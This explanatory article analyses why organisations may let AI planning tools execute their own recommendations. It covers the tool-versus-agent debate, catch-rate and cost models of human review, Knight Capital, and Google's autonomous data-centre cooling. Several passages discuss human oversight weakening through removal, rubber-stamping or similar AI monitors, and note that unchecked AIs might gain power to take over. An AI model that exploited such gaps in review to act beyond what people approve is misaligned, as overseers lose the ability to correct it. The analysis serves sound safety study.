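# Economic pressure on AI planning tools to carry out their own recommendations

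## Planning tools, oracles and agents

A planning tool is software that recommends a course of action to a person, who decides whether to carry it out. Organisations use these tools to route vehicles, order stock, adjust cooling plants, write program code, assess insurance claims and decide who gets a loan. Some writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, think this is a promising way to use very capable AI, because no plan is carried out until a person agrees to it. Others reply that the arrangement will not last, because checking each plan takes time and money, which gives organisations that depend on planning tools a constant reason to drop the check or keep it in name only.

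Route planning is a simple example of this arrangement. A driver enters a destination, and the software compares possible routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the one with the best score. The software cannot steer the car, so the driver can follow the route, ask for one that avoids the motorway, or ignore it because a neighbour said the bridge is closed.

### One calculation, two endings

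Google Maps was the example that Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, chose when he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. Among other complaints, Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, charged the institute with neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. He described each as a program of two steps. Step 1 is the same in both: calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. For a driver in a hurry, A is a route, P is minutes saved and D is the map plus the traffic reports. In step 2 the programs part:

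```
step 1 (both):   A = the action with the highest predicted P, given D
step 2 (tool):   display A, its likely consequences, and other
                 actions that would also score well
step 2 (agent):  execute A
```

"Tool AI" is Karnofsky's name for an AI that displays its recommendations instead of carrying them out. According to the wiki of LessWrong, the online forum where he published the post, people generally use the term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. "Planning tool" is a broader term that also covers simpler software, such as the programs that already recommend how much bread a supermarket should order.

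The data set in this scheme stays fixed while the program runs. This answers an objection Karnofsky had met several times, that a program needing more information to score its options would have to collect it, which is already a kind of action. He replied that the tool can display a proposal to collect more data, with its reasons, like any other recommendation. He also allowed it a small set of harmless, predetermined actions, such as querying an online service. That would cover a route planner that fetches live traffic data, but not a program that sends out cars to measure the traffic.

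Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate step 1 from step 2, they can have the program display its result instead of acting on it, and he thought they could do so with nearly all existing software. But separable steps also make it easy to turn a program that displays its result into one that acts on it. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, had pressed him on this a year earlier in a phone call and a series of emails, published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). Karnofsky had written out his imagined system as a few lines of code, ending in a command to report the best action. Tallinn asked whether it would not be "rather trivial" to add a main loop that used the same predictor to pursue a goal by itself. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", because a program able only to send packets of data might achieve less than a well-funded person with working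 arms and legs.

The loop Tallinn had in mind looks roughly like this:

```
repeat:
    A = the action with the highest predicted P, given D
    execute A
    D = D plus whatever happened
```

This requires no new training, the expensive process that sets a model's internal numbers from examples. The predictor in step 1, which took the effort to build, stays the same. Tallinn called this kind of system inherently unstable because anyone could connect a trivial "master" program to it, deliberately or through a bug.

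How easy it is to connect a planning tool to the means of carrying out its recommendations depends on what execution involves. In 2011 Karnofsky observed that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he thought "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Self-driving cars have indeed taken years of engineering, but Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute remarked in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that AI programmers were generally keener on them than on "just" doing maps. Many other recommendations can be carried out entirely on a computer. A proposed stock order consists of a product code and a quantity, the form in which a supplier's system already accepts it. The output of a language model is text, and the text that recommends a command can usually serve as the command. In such cases most of the work is writing a few lines of code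 and supplying a password or a permission.

However, the conversion does not improve step 1. Errors that a person used to stop now go through, and in the loop version each one also changes the data the program uses to calculate its next action. A planner that performed well with a careful human reader may therefore do worse alone.

### Oracles, and where the line to agents runs

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. For example, an AI is an oracle if it can tell an engineer whether a bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry but can do nothing else about the bridge or the lorry.

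On this definition, a planning tool looks like an oracle that answers only questions about what to do. Yudkowsky read Karnofsky's proposal that way and called it a "planning Oracle". Karnofsky resisted the label because the discussions he had seen treated an oracle as an agent with its own aims, confined by force, whereas his tool had no aims that anyone would need to restrain. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford and a co-author of the oracle paper, later allowed for both kinds of system. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a LessWrong summary of a chapter of his 2014 book, an oracle may be a tool without agency or a rational agent that can act only by giving answers. The word therefore describes how a system can affect the world, not how it works inside. This distinction matters for safety because restricting a system to answers limits both kinds in the same way, but lifting that restriction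 is much more dangerous if the system is an agent with its own aims.

Bostrom's scheme has two further types. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. Both are agents in the sense that matters for planning tools, because they choose actions and carry them out through means such as running code or sending orders. A system that waits for instructions can still be an agent. A contributor to the LessWrong thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* gave the example of a passenger who asks a tool for the quickest route home but tells an agent "Take me to my house". Both systems wait for a request, but only the agent drives the car.

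### The person's part

Suppose a delivery company's software proposes a route for every van, and a dispatcher reviews the proposals before the drivers set off. This example can illustrate most of the terms for the human's role.

To execute a recommendation is to carry it out, and either a person or software can do this. A driver who follows a proposed route executes it, and so does a self-driving van. In human review, a person checks a recommendation before execution and can refuse it, as when a dispatcher rejects a route before the vans leave. A manager may learn from reading yesterday's routes in a log, but this is not review in the same sense, because the vans have already driven them.

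The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops. If the software proposes 1,000 routes in a month, 20 of them under bridges too low for the van, and the dispatcher stops 15 of those 20, the catch rate is 75% and five vans are sent on routes they cannot complete. If N is the number of recommendations, b the share that are bad and c the catch rate, the number of bad recommendations executed is N × b × (1 − c). An organisation can reduce this number by paying for better software, which lowers b, or better review, which raises c.

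An override is a person's decision to replace the machine's recommendation with their own, as when a dispatcher sends a van by the ring road although the software proposed the town centre. Overrides can be mistakes. A dispatcher who refused every route would have a catch rate of 100%, but no goods would be delivered. A reviewer's value therefore depends on both the sound recommendations they reject and the bad ones they stop.

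Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking for oneself. For example, a dispatcher who knows about a low bridge might still approve a route under it because no warning appeared on the screen. Rubber-stamp approval is approval given as a formality, with little or no examination, as when a dispatcher selects all forty routes and approves them with one click. The two can look the same to an observer, but they have different causes. Automation bias, which psychologists have studied in experiments, can affect someone who is trying to do the job well. Rubber-stamping may be a sensible response to having ninety seconds to review forty routes, and a firm that wanted to end it would have to change the workload.

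Even a diligent reviewer can judge only what step 2 displays, which is a summary of the calculation. Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the oracle paper, argued in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that people judging the plans of a very capable AI would depend almost entirely on the quality of that summary, since the plan itself might be a long series of emails, payments and typed commands whose purpose no reader could work out. Yudkowsky used the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. When it recommends moving a pawn, the full explanation is a search through billions of possible continuations. A dispatcher can check a bridge height against a map, but nobody can check Deep Blue's pawn move that way, so the practical choice is to trust it or to play a move of one's own.

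### Three ways a reviewer stops mattering

The simplest change is to remove human review. The company connects the planner to the vans' navigation systems, and the dispatcher no longer sees the routes before they go out. The dispatcher then catches no bad routes, so the results depend entirely on the quality of the recommendations. Companies often remove review in parts, sending short routes straight out while long ones still wait for approval. Karnofsky described a mild version in 2012, suggesting that programmers might let a tool skip particular steps of human review in its proposals for collecting data once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. This is reasonable engineering advice, but a series of such decisions can gradually remove the reviewer.

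Approval that has become a formality is harder to detect. The dispatcher can still refuse a route but approves everything, and the company can truthfully tell a customer or a regulator that a person approves each one. A high approval rate does not show that the review is a formality, because an attentive reviewer of excellent software would also approve 99 routes in 100. The catch rate, meaning the share of bad recommendations the reviewer rejects, distinguishes attentive review from a formality. Measuring it requires knowing which recommendations were bad, for example by adding a few deliberately wrong ones to the queue.

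In replacement, an automated check takes over from the human reviewer. It may be a fixed rule that blocks any route under a bridge lower than the van, or a second AI that examines the first one's output. One commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a chain in which people monitor one AI that monitors a more powerful one. Replacement differs from removal because the check can still block a recommendation before it is carried out. The check may well catch more errors than the dispatcher did, since a rule about bridge heights works as well at the end of a shift as at the start. But it will also pass a route through a flooded street if nobody wrote a rule about floods. A second AI is more flexible, but if it closely resembles the first, it may share the same errors, and its approval then adds little information.

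An organisation can move from one of these conditions to another. A review that has become a formality is vulnerable to removal, since a manager who sees that the dispatcher approves everything will eventually question paying for the job. The cases that follow, from cooling plants and shops to software, insurance and credit, are easiest to compare under the headings of removal, formality and replacement.

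The cases must establish whether cost pressure pushes advisory systems down these paths. Tallinn raised an early form of the question in 2011, when he suggested that rival groups with powerful planning systems would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to shorten the time their systems spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought the point mattered little, because he expected the first group with such a system to win outright. Ordinary firms are in a different position, because their competitors use similar software and they would like to shrink their payrolls. Still, a firm that drops its reviewer may have done so because the software was better than the person, not because of cost. Cost can also be a reason to keep the reviewer, when one bad recommendation would be ruinous or a court would hold the firm responsible for it.

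Whether economic pressure leads planning tools to carry out their own recommendations matters for the claim that a system which only advises is safe, or at least safer. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that an AGI in tool mode could be "far more safe" than the same AGI in agent mode. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom were more guarded, writing that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction was a likely reason experts were not worried about advanced AI, and that he had since changed his view of the risks.

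His original claim depends on the program containing no instruction to bring anything about in the world, and on the user being free to discard what it displays. Automatic execution removes both conditions, while rubber-stamp approval leaves the program unchanged and removes only the user's judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who has led grantmaking for technical AI safety research at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described the resulting dilemma in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, when discussing the use of AIs to help make other AIs safe. People who check everything the AIs produce will slow the work down, but people who stop checking may give the AIs the power to take over.

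## The economic argument against human review

Karnofsky thought tool AI would be safer than an agent and expected it to be the usual form of advanced AI. In 2012 he wrote that it "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". If he was right, capable AI would arrive with a human reviewer already in place, and somebody would have to decide to remove that person.

Karnofsky's reasons, which a LessWrong contributor reprinted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, start from the software of the time, most of which already ran as a tool. Google Search displays results, and the chess program Rybka can display moves. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its top answers with a score for each. Such software kept overtaking people in new domains, and he saw no reason for the pattern to change with AGI. He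 also had an intuition, in which he was "not highly confident", that any intelligent system would score its possible actions in a separate step before executing one, as his two-step scheme requires.

These reasons concern what programmers can build. Karnofsky discussed what they would want to build only in answer to an objection he called the "race for power", that people would create agents to outrun rival teams. He replied that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and would not use the Singularity Institute's safety theories either because they would slow the project down. He concluded that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a reasonable argument about what a charity should work on, but it does not rule out the race. It also does not fit ordinary businesses, since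 nobody thinks a firm is reckless for letting software control a thermostat. One commenter under the reprinted post listed trading algorithms, autopilots and guided missiles as cases of people already handing control to machines that did the job better, and predicted that tools would not remain "mere tools for long".

### The slowest step

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, developed this objection into a full argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He expects agents to displace tools because they are worth more money and will be more intelligent. They are worth more because they replace the person who reviews and executes each recommendation. They will be more intelligent because a system that can choose actions learns better than one that cannot. The pressure he describes comes from the people who own and use the software, so the "want" in his title is a metaphor.

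Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) had already made the economic argument in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey first issued as a technical report in 2013. They warned that many factors would tempt the owners of an oracle to turn it into an agent. In one of their examples, the US armed forces wanted to move the operators of robot weapons from "in the loop", where the robot may fire only on a person's order, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. The operators of some missile-defence systems already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to become increasingly dominant wherever the stakes are high, opponents are active and decisions are urgent.

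Review can become a formality without anyone removing it. Doctors who come to trust APACHE, a program that gives medical advice, might start to act on its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly hard to challenge. Officials often follow procedures to the letter because this protects them from blame, and following an AI's recommendation would protect them even better. A reviewer can therefore have a personal reason to approve everything, whatever the employer wants.

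Gwern's argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. Let h be the share of the total time that human review takes, and suppose the machine's part of the work becomes s times faster. Then:

```
speed-up of the whole = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)
```

As the machine's speed-up s grows, the term (1 − h)/s shrinks towards zero and the overall speed-up approaches 1/h, where h is the share of the original time spent on human review. If review takes half the original time, the whole process can never become more than twice as fast, however fast the machine is. If review takes a tenth of the time, the limit is ten times as fast.

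For example, suppose software takes three minutes to plan a van's route and a dispatcher takes another three minutes to check it. The table shows what happens as the software gets faster while the dispatcher's speed stays the same.

| Planning time | Total with review | Total without review | Speed gained by dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 2 times |
| 18 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes | 11 times |
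| 1.8 seconds | 3.03 minutes | 0.03 minutes | 101 times |

The last column matters most for Gwern's argument. Each improvement in the software makes the dispatcher a larger share of the remaining delay, so the incentive to remove the dispatcher grows even though the dispatcher is no slower than before. Gwern concludes that at some point an owner may accept a machine that is worse than the person in many respects because it is so much faster or cheaper.

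However, the law limits how quickly one task can be finished, not how many tasks a firm can handle in a day. A delivery company can hire more dispatchers to check forty routes at once, so review adds to wages but takes little extra time. If the software finishes at midnight and the vans leave at seven in the morning, three minutes of checking does not delay them. Speed matters most when rivals are competing for the same opportunity, or when each step depends on the result of the previous one. A program that needs a hundred commands in sequence, with thirty seconds of human approval for each, spends fifty minutes waiting, and extra reviewers cannot shorten the wait.

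### Trading and chess

In high-frequency trading, algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, so no person can examine each decision. Gwern imagined a human overseer who accounted for half of an algorithm's delay. Speeding up everything else could then at most double its speed, a limit he called a crippling disadvantage. He thought the losses of the American broker Knight Capital in 2012 were "not too surprising". In his view, no firm in this business could have many people overseeing its algorithms and stay profitable, and without them problems are hard to stop in time.

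*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm, describes what went wrong. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The firm accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, and its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012, a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one of them. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched it on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that signalled to the function when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function.

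When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute of the fault.

People had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen gave no alerts, did not show the limits that applied and lagged when trading was heavy. The router kept trading while technicians searched for the cause. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

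Knight's loss supports Gwern on one point, because people could not follow a fast system well enough to stop it, and one of their interventions made things worse. But it is weak evidence that competition had forced Knight to give up the checks it lacked. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. A second technician could have done this once, after the new code was installed, without delaying any trades. The SEC also criticised Knight for lacking automatic controls, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Even if a firm cannot have a person approve every action, a person can still approve changes to the software and a program can check the actions.

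Knight lost $460 million of its own money, so for the most part it was not saving money at other people's expense. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when another of its systems mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that fault but did not reconsider its controls more broadly. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to the case record in NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

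Advanced chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team, is a better example of reviewers losing their value. In Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. During the late 1990s and early 2000s, players who were not even grandmasters began to win by choosing well among moves the computer suggested. From about 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings in advance. The 2007 date is Gwern's estimate, and he gives no tournament results to support it.

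Chess computers improved until a person who overrode them was more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. The case for removing the human reviewer therefore had little to do with speed or wages. But chess is unusually well suited to removing the reviewer, because the rules are fixed, the result is clear within hours and a blunder loses only a game. An insurer, by contrast, may not learn for years that it refused a valid claim.

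Gwern extends the point to aviation, noting that human error now causes the great majority of airline accidents and that pilots may not make flights safer overall. Accident records are poor evidence for the second claim because they include flights that pilots crashed but omit flights that pilots saved after a machine failed.

### Learning by acting

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, so a firm that keeps its AI in an advisory role will fall behind in the quality of the advice as well as in speed. The simplest of his reasons is that a system learns more from examples it chooses than from examples it happens to receive.

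Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a component fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000 of them before one is likely to fall close enough to the true value. If it can choose each test, it starts in the middle of the range, sees whether the component fails, and then tests the middle of the half that remains. Ten tests are enough, because halving the range ten times leaves about a thousandth of it. Gwern cites a general result that, for simple problems, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

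For some skills, passive data may contain no useful examples. A recording of a robot arm moving at random would probably never include a successful grip, so a program could not learn to grip by studying it. The program has to try a movement, see how close it came and try a better one. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It reached professional level by learning to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game had contained.

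AlphaGo is a poor example to use against human review, though, because its practice games took place inside a computer. A developer can train a program by letting it act in a simulation and then sell it as a planning tool that recommends moves to a person. Many of the "actions" that Gwern lists are also internal to the software, such as concentrating on part of an image, deciding how long to compute or selecting training examples. Human review of the final recommendations does not interfere with these actions. They are a reason to train AI systems by trial and error, but not to let the finished systems carry out their own recommendations.

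Review does hinder learning when nobody has a good simulation and the system can learn only from real results, because each trial must wait for approval and a cautious reviewer will tend to refuse the unusual actions that would teach the system most. Even so, a planning tool can learn from the recommendations that people accept. Gwern points out that Google Maps collects its users' location data, which shows what happened after it recommended a route, and that Google doubtless tests variations of the service on them. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic it predicts. He therefore calls it a "secret agent", although every driver remains free to ignore it.

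Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to only report its answer, which makes it as good as the tool, and it does better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it does not cover an agent that makes serious mistakes while it is still learning.

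### When a firm keeps its reviewer

Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of very large losses may slow or stop the move to agents, but he holds that "the pressure will always be there". How strong the pressure is depends on the task, and a simple rule shows what it depends on. Consider one recommendation, and let:

- p be the probability that it is wrong;
- q be the catch rate;
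- L be the loss if the firm executes a wrong recommendation;
- c be the cost of checking it;
- d be the cost of the delay.

Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the firm still loses p × (1 − q) × L on the errors that the reviewer misses, and it pays c + d as well. Review is therefore the cheaper choice as long as:

```
p × q × L > c + d
```

With invented numbers, suppose that 1% of recommendations are wrong, each error costs $1,000, and checking and delay together cost $5 per recommendation.

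| Catch rate | Share of the loss that the firm bears | Value of review to the firm | Cost of review | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | all | $8.00 | $5.00 | keep the reviewer |
| 15% | all | $1.50 | $5.00 | drop the reviewer |
| 80% | one fifth | $1.60 | $5.00 | drop the reviewer |

The choice between the first two cases depends on the catch rate, and the break-even point is 50%. Firms seldom know their own staff's catch rate, though researchers have measured it for people who supervise coding assistants.

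In the last case, the reviewer is as good as in the first, but customers or bystanders bear four fifths of each loss. Dropping the reviewer saves the firm $3.40 per recommendation and costs other people $6.40. Those people would want the firm to keep the reviewer, and so would the firm if a court or regulator made it pay the whole loss.

The rule also shows how better software can lead to more damage. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors saves only $4 per recommendation, less than the $5 the review costs. The firm therefore drops the position, even if it bears every loss itself. The number of wrong recommendations that go through then rises from two in every thousand to five. The firm is still better off, because its total cost per recommendation falls from $7 to $5, but other people may be worse off if they bear some of the losses.

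An automated check can be worth more to the firm than human review. Suppose a fixed rule catches 60% of the original errors and costs ten cents per recommendation. Its net value is $5.90 per recommendation, compared with $3 for the human reviewer, so the firm prefers the rule even though it lets through twice as many errors. Keeping the reviewer as well would lose money. Only 0.4% of recommendations are still wrong after the automated check, and catching 80% of those is worth $3.20 per recommendation, which is less than the $5 that review costs.

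The possibility of very large losses strengthens the case for human review. If a recommendation has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 billion loss, a reviewer who would catch a tenth of such errors is worth $100 per recommendation. But a firm with total assets of $10 million cannot lose more than that, so the same reviewer is worth only $1 to its owners. Review can therefore be worth much more to society as a whole than to the firm that pays for it.

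The rule leaves out the loss from good recommendations that reviewers reject. In chess, these rejections eventually did more harm than the reviewers' corrections did good. A firm should add this loss to c + d. The rule also requires the firm to know p and L, and Knight's managers evidently did not expect their router to lose anything close to $460 million. The catch rate also depends on more than effort, because, as Armstrong argued, a summary that omits a plan's main drawback can mislead even a careful reader.

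These quantities change as AI improves. More reliable software lowers p and faster software raises the relative cost of delay, and both favour removing the reviewer. But firms also give better software more important decisions, which raises L and can make review worthwhile again. Google Maps is a special case because its customers check the routes as they drive, so Google doesn't pay for their time as it would if they were employees.

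### Where the critics disagree

Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disputes the idea that the most valuable AI will be the most agent-like. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to picturing advanced AI as a rational agent with a goal, a habit he traced to an idealised model of human decision makers. He preferred to ask how people develop AI systems and what services the systems provide. A company that wants its contracts translated can buy a translation service, and would gain little from an AI with wide-ranging plans of its own. A narrow service is also easier to test and replace. Gwern's own reading list summarises Drexler's view as predicting that narrow tool AI will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

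If Drexler is right, businesses may never need a single general agent with power over many parts of the economy, the case that worries most writers on AI safety. But a narrow service can still execute its output without review. Knight's order router did one limited job, and nobody approved its orders. Drexler's argument is a better answer to fears about general agents than to the claim that firms will remove their reviewers.

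Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, rejects Gwern's claim about learning. He accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he does not argue that a person must always approve their actions. But he thinks tools and agents suit different tasks, and that training a model to make predictions on a fixed set of data is hard to beat as a way to turn computing power into intelligence. He compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to a forklift with a light adapter. The forklift was the next-word predictor, which took 99.9% of the computation, and the adapter was the little further training that made it a useful chatbot.

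On this view, a firm that uses AI only for advice need not get worse advice than its competitors. Developers have since made trial-and-error training a much larger part of their work, so the 99.9% figure describes an earlier generation of models. If Barak is right, it is also easier to turn a tool into an agent, because the predictor is the expensive part of the system and anyone who owns one can afford the small addition that makes it act, much as Tallinn suggested with his loop.

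In their essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng and colleagues argue that more capable AI does not have to be more autonomous. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it as a decision that developers make separately from capability. To illustrate this, they describe how one agent, with the same model, software tools and request, would work with a user who acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. When the user is an operator, the agent may suggest actions but executes none without approval, which makes it a planning tool. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work itself, asking for advice along the way.

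Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, where mistakes cause large losses and someone must answer for them. In the decision rule, these tasks have a large L. They note that by 2025 companies were already selling agents such as OpenAI's Operator, which acts on websites for its user, and Cognition's Devin, which writes software. Their essay shows that developers can choose to keep the user in charge, but developers whose customers want to save time still have a reason not to. They also propose that an independent body issue certificates stating how autonomously an agent behaves, which could change that incentive if customers, insurers or regulators demanded them.

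In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much economic growth a society would give up by allowing AI tools but not AI agents. He compared two scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI agents can do any job a person can, each agent does the work of one to ten people, and firms can create more agents by buying more computing hardware. He ran his model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

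Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and by 2.6 points in the median run. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large, although the report elsewhere gives figures of three times and nearly four. A steady lead of 2.6 points would make it only about 1.7 times as large after twenty years, so a minority of runs with explosive growth probably account for much of the average. Tool World came out ahead in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and computing hardware was scarce.

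Much of the result follows from the assumptions, as Sytsma acknowledges. He ties growth in Tool World to the size of the human population and removes that limit in Agent World. He also assumes that Agent World has solved its safety problems and that the change causes no unemployment costs or political resistance. Tool World excludes an AI that does nearly all of a job and waits for a person's approval at the end, so it is more restrictive than human review. The model is therefore little help in estimating how much growth an economy would lose by keeping reviewers. The largest gains occurred when agents made up more than 90% of researchers, and the gains were small when the share was between 10% and 50%.

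Sytsma supports Gwern's view that the incentive to build agents is strong, and estimates that reaching Agent World a year earlier could be worth around 60% of annual GDP. But he calculates that forgoing Agent World until 2045 would still be justified if it brought benefits outside the model, such as safety or stability, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on how strongly people dislike risk. A government could decide that avoiding a catastrophe is worth that much, but a single firm would pay the full $5 for every human check and receive only a small part of the benefit.

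## Cooling Google's data centres

Google has published accounts of a planning tool from before and after it let the tool carry out its own recommendations. The tool chose settings for the cooling plants of Google's data centres, where pumps, cooling towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines) remove the heat that servers give off. This equipment works towards setpoints, which are target values such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. Too much cooling wastes electricity, while too little can slow or damage the servers.

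The tool's predecessor only made predictions. In *Better data centers through machine learning* (2014), Kava described how Jim Gao, an engineer on Google's data centre team, had started a side project that used neural networks to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE). This is the energy a whole building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so a PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20%. According to Kava, the predictions were 99.6% accurate, and staff used them to adjust the cooling when they had to take some servers offline for a few days. Accuracy alone does not show how much energy a model saves, and *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect the two.

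### Advice that operators applied by hand

By 2016 Gao was working with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on software that recommended settings. Evans and Gao explain in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016) that they trained one group of neural networks on past sensor readings to predict future PUE. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended setting would keep the plant within its operating limits.

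The team tested the software in a working data centre by turning its recommendations on and off. With them on, cooling used 40% less energy, and the building's total overhead fell by 15%. If that whole reduction came from cooling, cooling made up a little under two fifths of the overhead. The same post describes the 40% saving as consistent but also as "up to" 40%, and its graph shows a single typical day, so it is safer to treat the figure as the result of one trial.

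Operators vetted the recommendations and applied them. Neither Google post about the system reports how many they refused or how many of those refusals were right, so it is unknown how often they caught bad recommendations. According to ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI*, Google had begun with 1% of its servers and planned to extend the software to all its data centres the following year. Each additional site would have needed operators to vet and apply the recommendations.

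### 288 decisions a day

In 2018 Google let the software control the cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, write that the idea came from operators who had been using the recommendations. They had learned, for instance, that it was better to spread the cooling load across more equipment, but said that applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether the software could achieve similar savings without manual work.

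The new system repeated the following steps:

```
every five minutes:
    read thousands of sensors in the data centre
    for each candidate combination of actions:
        predict future energy use and temperature
        discard it if confidence is low
            or it would break a safety limit
    choose the remaining combination with the lowest energy use
    send it to the data centre's local controller
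    if it also passes the local controller's limits, execute it
```

This is close to the loop Tallinn sketched in 2011, with checks added before execution. A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day, and checking each one for five minutes would take an operator all 24 hours. The table shows how the checking time changes with the length of the cycle.

| Time between recommendations | Recommendations per day | Work per day at one minute each | Work per day at five minutes each |
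|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 24 | 24 minutes | 2 hours |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 4.8 hours | 24 hours |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 48 hours | 240 hours |

Checking recommendations 24 hours a day, seven days a week, takes more than four full-time employees per site, not counting cover for holidays or sickness. Even with enough staff, by the end of a five-minute check the approved setting would be based on old sensor readings and the next recommendation would already have arrived.

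These figures give the cost of full review at the speed of the 2018 system. Google has not said how often the 2016 version issued recommendations, and its operators may have handled far fewer. An hourly schedule would have kept review affordable, but the plant would have responded more slowly to changes in weather and server load. Google has not published how much this would have reduced the saving.

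The operators complained about both checking the recommendations and applying them. Google could have automated only the second task and still required a person to approve each change. But an operator answering 288 approval prompts a day would have had little reason to read them closely.

### The checks that replaced vetting

Google replaced human vetting mostly with automated checks. The system estimated how confident it was that each of billions of possible actions was good, and eliminated those with low confidence. It then checked its choice against safety limits defined by the operators. The data centre's local controller checked the instruction again against its own limits, so a fault in the cloud software could not by itself push the plant outside them.

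Other safeguards applied after execution. The system monitored the plant continuously, and if a safety limit was broken, control passed automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, which returned the plant to the rules that had run it before. In the military terms that Sotala and Yampolskiy borrowed, the operators had moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

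Gamble and Gao also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. This was sensible if experience showed the old limits were too cautious, but it also meant the system would get more freedom over time, with no operator approving the individual changes.

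Under the old arrangement, an operator who knew that a technician was working on a pump could refuse a setting that relied on it. The software would need a sensor or a rule to account for the work. Google kept people who could intervene, but they now had to notice such problems themselves because they no longer reviewed each change.

### Why 30% is not a step down from 40%

When Google introduced direct control, the system used 12% less energy than the historical baseline for each unit of cooling it produced. Nine months later the improvement was around 30%. These savings are not comparable with those from when operators checked the software, so they don't show that it saved less once the checks stopped.

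The 40% saving was in the total energy used for cooling, and it came from turning recommendations on and off in one data centre. The 30% saving was in energy per ton of cooling, a unit equal to about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed, and it was an average against past performance. The second system also worked within deliberately narrow limits. These figures therefore cannot show whether direct control saved more or less energy than advice would have in the same buildings. The clear benefit of direct control was that it saved operators time.

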